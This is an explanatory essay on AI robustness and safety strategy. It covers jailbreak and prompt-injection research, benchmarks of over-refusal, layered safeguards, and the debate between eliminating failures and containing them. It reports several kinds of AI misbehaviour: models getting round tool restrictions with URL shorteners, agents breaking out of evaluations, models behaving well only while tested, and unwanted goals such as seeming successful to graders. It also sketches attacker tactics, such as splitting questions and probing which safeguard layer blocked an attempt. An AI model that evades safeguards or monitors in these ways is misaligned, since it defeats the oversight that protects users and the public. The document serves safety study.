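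Suppose we measure the distance between two prompts by counting changed words. If a prompt is a list of 1,000 independent random words and a model fails on 1% of such lists, the formula that Mahloujifar and colleagues use implies that, for 99% of the lists, changing at most 96 words is enough to produce one on which the model fails. This calculation assumes that the words are independent, but in real text each word depends heavily on its neighbours. Changing 96 words can also turn a request for a recipe into a request for a weapon, so the new prompt may deserve a different answer.

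Distances between the vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent words inside a model are easy to compute, but that isn't enough to make the geometric proofs apply. Almost every point in the vector space lies between words and corresponds to no text that anyone could type, and no one knows how real prompts are distributed in that space. The distances also depend on the model's training, so a model may mistakenly place a disguised harmful request close to harmless ones even though their meanings differ.

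Chen and colleagues treat each harmful prompt separately, so they don't need one distance for the whole space. They assume that, at each prompt, the model's interpretation of the harm changes only with movement in certain directions. A very small step at right angles to all of those directions then leaves the interpretation unchanged. In their experiments, successful jailbreaks got models to answer largely by changing the part of the decision that the model's interpretation of harm doesn't explain. This gives a workable definition of a change that preserves meaning, but it covers only tiny steps and only meaning as the attacked model represents it.

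Another substitute is a set of paraphrases. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) groups rewordings with the same intent and checks whether a model accepts some and refuses others. This is enough to measure inconsistency, but a concentration proof would also have to show how fast a set of prompts grows when you add every paraphrase of its members, and nobody can list every paraphrase. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that the same problem limits adversarial training, because developers can't search all possible rewordings in advance.

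The distance between prompts hardly matters for jailbreaks, because instructions for making a weapon are a failure whatever the prompt was. A proof that almost every prompt has a failure close to it would therefore show more than an attacker needs, so the lack of such a proof should give developers little reassurance.

### Harm is harder to define than a wrong label

Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025, first circulated as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*) that attacks on language models are harder to define, prevent and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. A program can check whether a classifier mislabeled a picture, but harm has no formal definition, so researchers at first searched answers for set phrases and now usually use another language model to judge them.

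Rando and colleagues find several faults with using language models to judge whether answers are harmful. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if it would be useless to a criminal. A defence that filters answers with a similar model can score almost perfectly because it makes the same mistakes as the judge. People without expertise don't judge well either, since they can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

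The theorems have this weakness too. The proofs by Wolf, Bhatt and their colleagues hold for any behaviour score that meets the stated conditions, but they don't show how to construct a score that measures harm.

The limit that ambiguous pictures place on accuracy carries over to language models more easily than the geometric results do. If people disagree about whether an answer is harmful, no model can satisfy all of them. Zaremba and colleagues found that even human evaluators often disagreed about requests for illicit advice. The attacking program often found a wording that the model could answer without clearly breaking the policy.

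Rando and colleagues argue that an attacker can get forbidden information from a model by splitting a question into harmless-looking parts. This is their reply to the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. They accept that newer models may fail less often on average, but see barely any improvement in the worst case. That is fair if they mean guarantees, since nobody has one for a general-purpose chatbot. But it understates the progress shown in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which determined experts needed far longer to break the newer of two systems.

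### Helpfulness against refusal

Over-refusal, or declining a request that a model should have answered, is the closest counterpart to the accuracy that image classifiers lose when developers make them robust. One step of Tsipras and colleagues' proof, that a system has to treat identical inputs the same way, carries over directly.

Suppose 1,000 people send a chatbot exactly the same question about the fatal dose of a medicine, and 10 of them plan a poisoning. A model that sees only the text can't refuse the 10 more often than the other 990. More training won't help, because the text doesn't show who is planning a poisoning. The developer can look for that information elsewhere, for example by checking who the user is, or the model can give a partial answer that helps a worried parent but not a poisoner.

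Most measured over-refusal isn't of this kind, because researchers test for it with prompts that people can recognise as harmless. On these prompts, the evidence suggests that the trade-off depends on the model and its training.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 leading models 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three that posed the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and one from a tightly controlled organism or a toxin. Refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was the best at telling these cases apart but had only the seventh-highest refusal rate, which suggests that telling them apart doesn't require refusing the most. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions at telling them apart and was no better at catching the riskiest prompts.

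These figures call for some caution. Even the riskiest prompts describe research that may be legitimate, so refusing them isn't always right. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code, so Weidener and colleagues attribute them more to the service they used to access the models than to the models themselves.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) provides similar evidence from robot control. It tested 72 models, which refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average. Across all the models, a model's refusal rate for harmless instructions barely correlated with how often it obeyed harmful ones. But within model families that rarely obeyed harmful instructions, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless ones.

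Both patterns make sense if each model has some ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and its developer chooses how cautious to make it. A more cautious model refuses more requests of both kinds, while a model that distinguishes them better can refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) shows the effect of caution directly. Artificially strengthening a model's internal tendency to refuse made it refuse more of both harmful and harmless prompts, and the gap between the two refusal rates was widest at moderate strengths.

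*OPIUM* (2026) shows that a better method can make a model refuse more harmful requests and also answer more harmless ones than it did untreated. The untreated Qwen2.5-7B model complied with 32.5% of harmful requests and fully answered 56.3% of harmless ones that looked suspicious. Simply strengthening refusal cut these figures to 14.1% and 38.4%. The new method gave 27.5% and 61.3%, though it blocked far fewer harmful requests than the simple method did. On a Llama model, it answered only 2 percentage points more of the harmless requests than the simple method.

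*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) traces some over-refusal to training methods. Training updates from harmful prompts can also make a model more likely to refuse similar harmless ones. A sufficient condition for this effect held for 70% to 84% of the wrongly refused prompts, depending on the model and the stage of training, but other causes may also have contributed.

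The trade-off isn't fixed, but it isn't shrinking steadily, as the decline in Claude Opus 4.7 shows. Models also still have plenty of room to improve. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a test of national security and public safety questions, no model kept both harmful compliance below 15% and over-refusal below 2%.

### Model size

Robust image classifiers needed larger networks, more data and more computation than ordinary ones. Language models show some of the same pattern, but the formulas don't transfer. Bubeck and Sellke's law requires inputs with a fixed number of values, which texts don't have. It also requires a model that fits the noise in its training data, and pretraining on a large collection of text doesn't normally produce one.

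*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured how a model's size affects its vulnerability to attacks, mostly on classification tasks. Without safety training, larger models weren't reliably harder to fool. In a film review task, an attack succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million parameters and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

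With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computing to reach a given level of robustness. When attacker and defender both doubled their computing, the attacker's success rate rose. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so defence might eventually require less computing than attack, but only if the trend continues well beyond the sizes tested.

The benefit of size also depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the computing needed to get a model to comply with half of a set of harmful requests. Going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters raised this amount 20-fold for an attack that uses the model's internals, but only 2.8-fold for one that uses ready-made templates and needs little computing. Much of the 20-fold rise probably comes from the extra computing needed to run a model 14 times larger.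 With ten attempts per request, the template attack still succeeded 94% of the time against the larger model.

Further training sometimes made models more vulnerable to attack. In one family of models that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested, the low-effort attack succeeded 50% of the time after the first stage of instruction training and 90% after the last. Safety training of a different model cut one attack's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised another's from 36% to 67%.

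Using a lot of computing to find attacks for training can nevertheless make a model much more robust. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to find prompt injections, using about as much computing as it uses for reinforcement learning on a recent production model. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on the attacks that model found. In a test based on scenarios from an outside competition, the attacking model succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. In tests with attacks and types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks, and 89% in the best case. Wallace and colleagues still write that robustness "remains far from solved".

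Comparisons between companies also suggest that training matters more than general ability for resisting attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which attackers succeeded in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model. Model family and training method explained these differences better than capability did. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three of Anthropic's models and found that resistance to jailbreaks did not improve steadily from one version to the next.

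### Reasoning time

Language models can defend against attacks by reasoning for longer before answering, which ordinary image classifiers can't do. Zaremba and colleagues tested this defence on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without training the models against the attacks. On tasks with an unambiguous rule, the attacks' success rate often fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also tends to improve ordinary performance, so in these cases the models became more robust without losing accuracy.

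In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found similar gains in open models. When they raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, one model ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from about 35%. Refusals of plainly harmful requests hardly changed. The prompts in the planted-instruction test told the model not to follow such instructions, so it could check its answer against a clear rule, whereas harmful requests are often more ambiguous.

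The benefit can reverse if attackers can read the reasoning. If each token of reasoning had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of revealing something forbidden, the chance of at least one leak would be about 1% in 100 tokens and 80% in 16,000. In Wu and colleagues' injection test, one model's reasoning stayed free of the planted instruction in about 90% of cases at 100 tokens, but in fewer than 20% at 16,000. Whether this does damage depends on what the attacker wants, since a model may consider a planted instruction in its reasoning and then reject it.

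Other measurements of how reasoning affects safety are mixed. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested models on harmful aims they had to piece together from scattered information. Safe responses to short prompts rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 91% at medium, but only to 92% at high. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, found that most of nine reasoning models resisted pressure in conversation better than ordinary models, though misleading suggestions worked on all nine. By contrast, *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that its measure of lost alignment under altered prompts rose to 33.1% as reasoning grew to 4,096 tokens. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a competition covering 22 models, extra reasoning helped one model slightly and another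 hardly at all.

Language models differ too much from the image settings in these theorems for the numbers to carry over. The trade-offs in making a language model robust depend on the attack, the clarity of the rule and the training method, and developers have to measure them.

### Attacks, everyday failures and unwanted goals

Suppose a model fails on one ordinary prompt in a million. Someone who sends 20 prompts a day would see a failure about once every 137 years, while a service with 100 million such users would see 2,000 failures a day. Neither figure is much help in estimating how long an attacker would take to find a failure, because an attacker searches for one deliberately.

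Kalai and Vempala's theorem about hallucination applies to ordinary use, since it assumes that nobody writes a misleading prompt. The theorems about small changes, revived behaviour and rewriting guardrails mainly matter when someone is looking for a weakness. A developer could solve the problem of hallucination in ordinary use without solving the problem of deliberate attacks, or the other way round.

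A model might also misbehave because training has given it a goal its developers didn't intend, such as appearing successful to whoever grades its work. Making the model robust to its inputs would not ensure that it has the right goals, because it could interpret every prompt correctly, answer every paraphrase consistently and resist every outside attacker while still pursuing the wrong goal. An email assistant that obeys a stranger's planted instruction, on the other hand, may have no unwanted goal of its own.

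Most of the theorems have no bearing on which goals training produces. Wolf and colleagues come closest, because their bad source is something that training failed to remove. But they define it only by the text it would write, so the definition could cover both a model that pursues a harmful goal and one that imitates a villain because the prompt sets up a story. They also analyse the model after training has finished, when only prompts can change its behaviour.

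The results about universal checkers apply to systems with unwanted goals, but they don't show that training tends to produce such goals or that nobody could detect them in a particular model.

Unwanted goals would also make gaps in guardrails more dangerous. A filter that misses a few rare outputs may be adequate for a model that produces them only by accident. But a model pursuing an unwanted goal may search for those outputs to get past the filter, even without an outside attacker.

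## Whether safety should aim at elimination or containment

Developers who can't rule out a failure still have to decide how hard to try to prevent it. Supporters of elimination and containment disagree about which failures society can tolerate and whether proofs of safety are achievable for systems that matter.

### Raising the attacker's costs

Apostol Vassilev's proof about guardrails establishes less than NIST's announcement of it claimed, but the practical goal he draws from it is worth considering separately. In the announcement, he describes a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". Companies would work toward this by employing red teams to find working attacks before criminals do, and by preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev points out that unknown flaws in conventional software have often been so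 hard to find and exploit that only governments could afford to do so.

This goal makes sense against attackers who want money. Suppose an expert needs 100 hours, at $100 an hour, to find a jailbreak that would earn a thief $5,000. The thief would lose $5,000 by paying for the search. But Vassilev also notes that once a flaw is found in one company's system, hackers soon try it on others. If ten thieves split the cost of the jailbreak and each can earn $5,000 from it, each makes a profit of $4,000. A government or a terrorist group may not need to make a profit.

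A proof that attacks will always require substantial effort would strengthen the case for this strategy. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argued that no fast method can estimate how many mistakes a model may make in answering forbidden requests, which would hinder attackers as well as developers. Their argument relies on the randomised version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That version was disproved along with the original in October 2026, because an ordinary algorithm also counts as a randomised one, so the argument has lost its mathematical support. Attackers also don't need to predict a model's mistakes, since they can try prompts until one works.

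### Tolerable rates of failure

Engineers in other fields have long accepted that some of what they build will fail. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) cites estimates that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theoretical understanding later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. It also describes the societal risk curve, which sets how often society will accept accidents of each size. A regulator could, for example, accept one accident a year that kills one person, but only one every 100,000 years that kills a thousand. Several industries sort systems into safety integrity levels, with stricter requirements where a failure would do more harm.

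Applying such a limit requires knowing the failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That is a little generous, since a car that fails once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of passing the test. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that takes about three million miles without a failure.

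The result also holds only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers becoming more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to the cars. People who attack language models change their behaviour deliberately, so a failure rate measured on last year's attacks may be a poor estimate of this year's rate.

### What small rates add up to

A model that fails once in ten million uses still fails 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year, if it is used a billion times a day. If the failures are wrong opening hours for shops, hardly anyone will mind. But if one failure in a million sets off an irreversible disaster, the chance of a disaster is about 3.6% in the first year and 52% over 20 years.

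To average less than one failure a year at that volume, the model would have to fail less than once in 365 billion uses. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take more than a trillion trials without a failure, all of them representative of real use.

Developers try to reach low failure rates by combining safeguards. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three, but if the same attacks defeat every layer, the second and third layers add nothing and 10% get through.

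Even a small overlap in what the layers miss makes a large difference. Suppose each of the three layers misses 10% of attacks. If 1% of all attacks defeat all three for a shared reason, and the layers miss other attacks independently, about 1.07% of attacks get through. That is more than ten times the 0.1% that would get through with full independence.

Attackers look for weaknesses that several safeguards share. A request written in cipher might get past three filters that were all trained on ordinary language, but it wouldn't change what a separate permission check allows. Layers that work in different ways therefore protect better than extra copies of the same filter.

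Feedback helps attackers too. With three independent layers, an attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs about 1,000 tries on average. If the product reveals which layer blocked each attempt, and the attacker can keep whatever got past the others, the average falls to about 30. Developers can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked the attempt, and by suspending accounts after repeated attempts.

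### Why some failures call for elimination

Containment depends on people being able to recover from a failure. A bank can often reverse a mistaken payment, but nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread. Dalrymple and colleagues cite experts who believe that advanced AI could threaten human survival or permanently deprive people of control over their future. Planning to learn from the first incident and repair the system would not help with a failure of that kind.

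Supporters of elimination also doubt that testing can find the failures that matter. A red team may miss a weakness that a more capable adversary finds. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They add that a model might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

Models sometimes find ways around restrictions by themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used URL-shortening services to avoid limits in its tool for fetching web pages, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. These cases aren't evidence of a plan to escape human control, but a more capable system with an unwanted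 goal could use the same ability to find a gap its developers missed.

### Guarantees for restricted systems

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods that they call guaranteed safe AI. Each method combines three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
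- a verifier, which produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model

Suppose an AI controls the heater of a chemical tank that is now at 60 degrees and must never exceed 80. The world model predicts only that each minute of heating adds between 0 and 5 degrees. The verifier can approve a plan to heat the tank for three minutes, because the temperature can't pass 75. It has to reject a plan to heat the tank for five minutes, because the temperature could reach 85. The verifier checks only the plan, so nobody needs to understand how the AI produced it.

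If the temperature rises by 7 degrees in the first minute, the world model is wrong and the guarantee no longer holds. A monitor can detect this and hand control to a simple backup that turns the heater off. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply defending the position paper, describes a design in which the verifier looks only a few steps ahead and checks that the backup could still return the system to safety.

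Dalrymple and colleagues do not require an absolute guarantee. They accept a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, and they allow for errors in the world model. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is 99% for 100 steps and 37% for 10,000. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time, then switching it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

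Dalrymple and colleagues' programme thus includes much of what supporters of containment want, such as tolerated levels of risk, monitoring and backups. Their main disagreement with those supporters is about evidence, because they think tests alone can't justify enough confidence in a system that could cause a catastrophe.

Guarantees are most realistic for narrow tasks. The paper suggests machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working after a set time. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites a precedent from ordinary software, the operating system core seL4, which researchers checked mathematically against a specification of what it should do. But it notes that such proofs assume a fixed and known machine, whereas designers of AI systems know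 the environment only partly.

### What the critics dispute

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to guarantee that the Perseverance Mars lander's software had no internal faults of certain kinds, but the guarantee didn't cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites a historical failure rate of about 50% for Mars missions and an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

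In a harder example, from biology, Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a whole human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

This is a strong objection to one of the examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a DNA synthesiser that must reject every harmful sequence. It is much weaker against a synthesiser that must refuse the pathogens on a fixed list, because comparing a sequence with a list doesn't require simulating the body. That synthesiser might still make a dangerous virus that isn't on the list.

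In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the approach only moves the problem, because developers then have to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time working out specific threats. Yu (2026) supports part of this objection in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of models that learn to predict the effects of actions. Yu concludes that accurate predictions don't establish safety, since errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

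*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be reliable without being exact if it gives a range that includes what happens, as in the tank example. All approaches to safety depend on assumptions about the world, and this one makes them explicit so that others can challenge them.

The reply works well for temperatures but much less well for people. A world model that allowed for everything anyone might do with a chatbot's answer would never be wrong, but the verifier would then have to reject nearly all answers, because somebody could misuse almost any of them. For the verifier to approve useful answers, the developers would have to assume something about how people behave, and that assumption could be false.

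AI may make the proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists research on how language models are making software verification feasible at a much larger scale. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a world model while building a simplified version that a verifier can analyse. This progress would help most where developers can already state what they want to prove. It would not by itself settle what counts as harm, and a proof based on a mistaken world model would still give false assurance.

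### A proof that containment is impossible

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* presents an impossibility result for containment also. Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to people, and lets it act otherwise. This standard is much stricter than keeping failures rare and limited, because the strategy must never allow a harmful action or block a harmless one.

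Their proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop:

1. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T that can't affect the outside world. Write a new program that runs T and, if T stops, performs a harmful action.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T stops, so the checker's verdict on it would reveal whether T stops.
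4. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case. The checker therefore can't exist.

The basic theorem rules out a checker that is right about all programs. Alfonseca and colleagues extend it to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine can run any program and that its input is as complex as the state of the world. No checker can be right about every input to a machine that runs whatever program it receives and can then do harm. But the proof doesn't cover a machine that has no harmful action available, even if it can run any program, because a checker could always answer "harmless" and be right.

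Like the other theorems about universal checkers, this one assumes no limit on running time. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that someone has already defined harm precisely. This makes the defenders' task easier, but perfect control is still impossible.

The theorem establishes that any proposed checker will give a wrong answer or never answer for at least one program, but it doesn't show that such programs are common or that a dangerous machine could find one.

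Here too, the theorem doesn't rule out a gatekeeper that blocks every program it can't verify. This gatekeeper would block some harmless programs, so the machine would not count as containable by the paper's definition, but it could still be safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling. They argue that similar restrictions would prevent a superintelligence from helping with epidemics, poverty or climate change. The theorem doesn't support that claim, because a machine could propose a vaccine for people to test without being able to act on its own. They also raise a more serious worry, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that even a narrow channel of communication may be unsafe, because the machine could affect the world through the people who read its proposals.

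### Containment depends on noticing failures

A developer can't limit the damage from a failure that nobody notices. Verma argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that AI companies quickly restricted their agents after some broke out of evaluations and reached real systems in the summer of 2026, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the agents can do. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

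Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, shows how a research programme can move from elimination towards containment. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to fully explain its models' mechanisms. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now focuses on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity and investigations into the causes of unwanted behaviour.

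A complete explanation of a model could have helped with elimination, because developers might have used it to check that the model contained no harmful mechanism. The newer tools are better suited to containment. They can catch some problems that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure whether they had succeeded. Both decisions were based on what researchers expected to be useful soon, so they are not evidence that a complete explanation is impossible.

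### Matching the goal to the failure

The better goal depends on how severe a failure is, whether anyone can undo it, and whether someone is trying to cause it.

| Failure | Severity | Can people undo it? | Attacker | Suitable goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives the wrong opening hours | Low | Usually | Rarely | Containment, with an accepted error rate |
| An agent submits a form by mistake | Varies | Sometimes | Not needed | Containment, with approval for important forms |
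| A planted instruction makes an assistant send out private files | High | No | Yes | Elimination, through permissions |
| A model gives expert help with a biological weapon | Extreme | No | Yes | Elimination if possible |
| A system permanently takes control from people | Extreme | No | Possibly the system itself | Elimination |

An average error rate is a suitable measure when a model answers questions about opening hours. When someone asks a model for help with weapons, the time and money needed to get the first useful answer matter more, because one such answer may be enough to cause harm.

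A failure's severity determines how much effort eliminating it deserves, but not whether it can be eliminated. That depends largely on whether software can detect the forbidden event exactly. The email assistant's permission check can detect every attempt to send a file, but no comparable program can detect every piece of text that would help someone build a weapon.

The weapon case is therefore the hardest, because the harm needs to be eliminated and current methods can only contain it. A developer can combine different kinds of safeguards, give the full model only to approved users, or remove dangerous material from its training data. If the remaining risk is too high, the developer can withhold the model. Dalrymple and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers once a system passes certain thresholds of risk or capability, as regulators already do for aircraft and nuclear power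 plants. Under such a rule, showing that testers had found no serious failure would not be enough for a developer to release the system.
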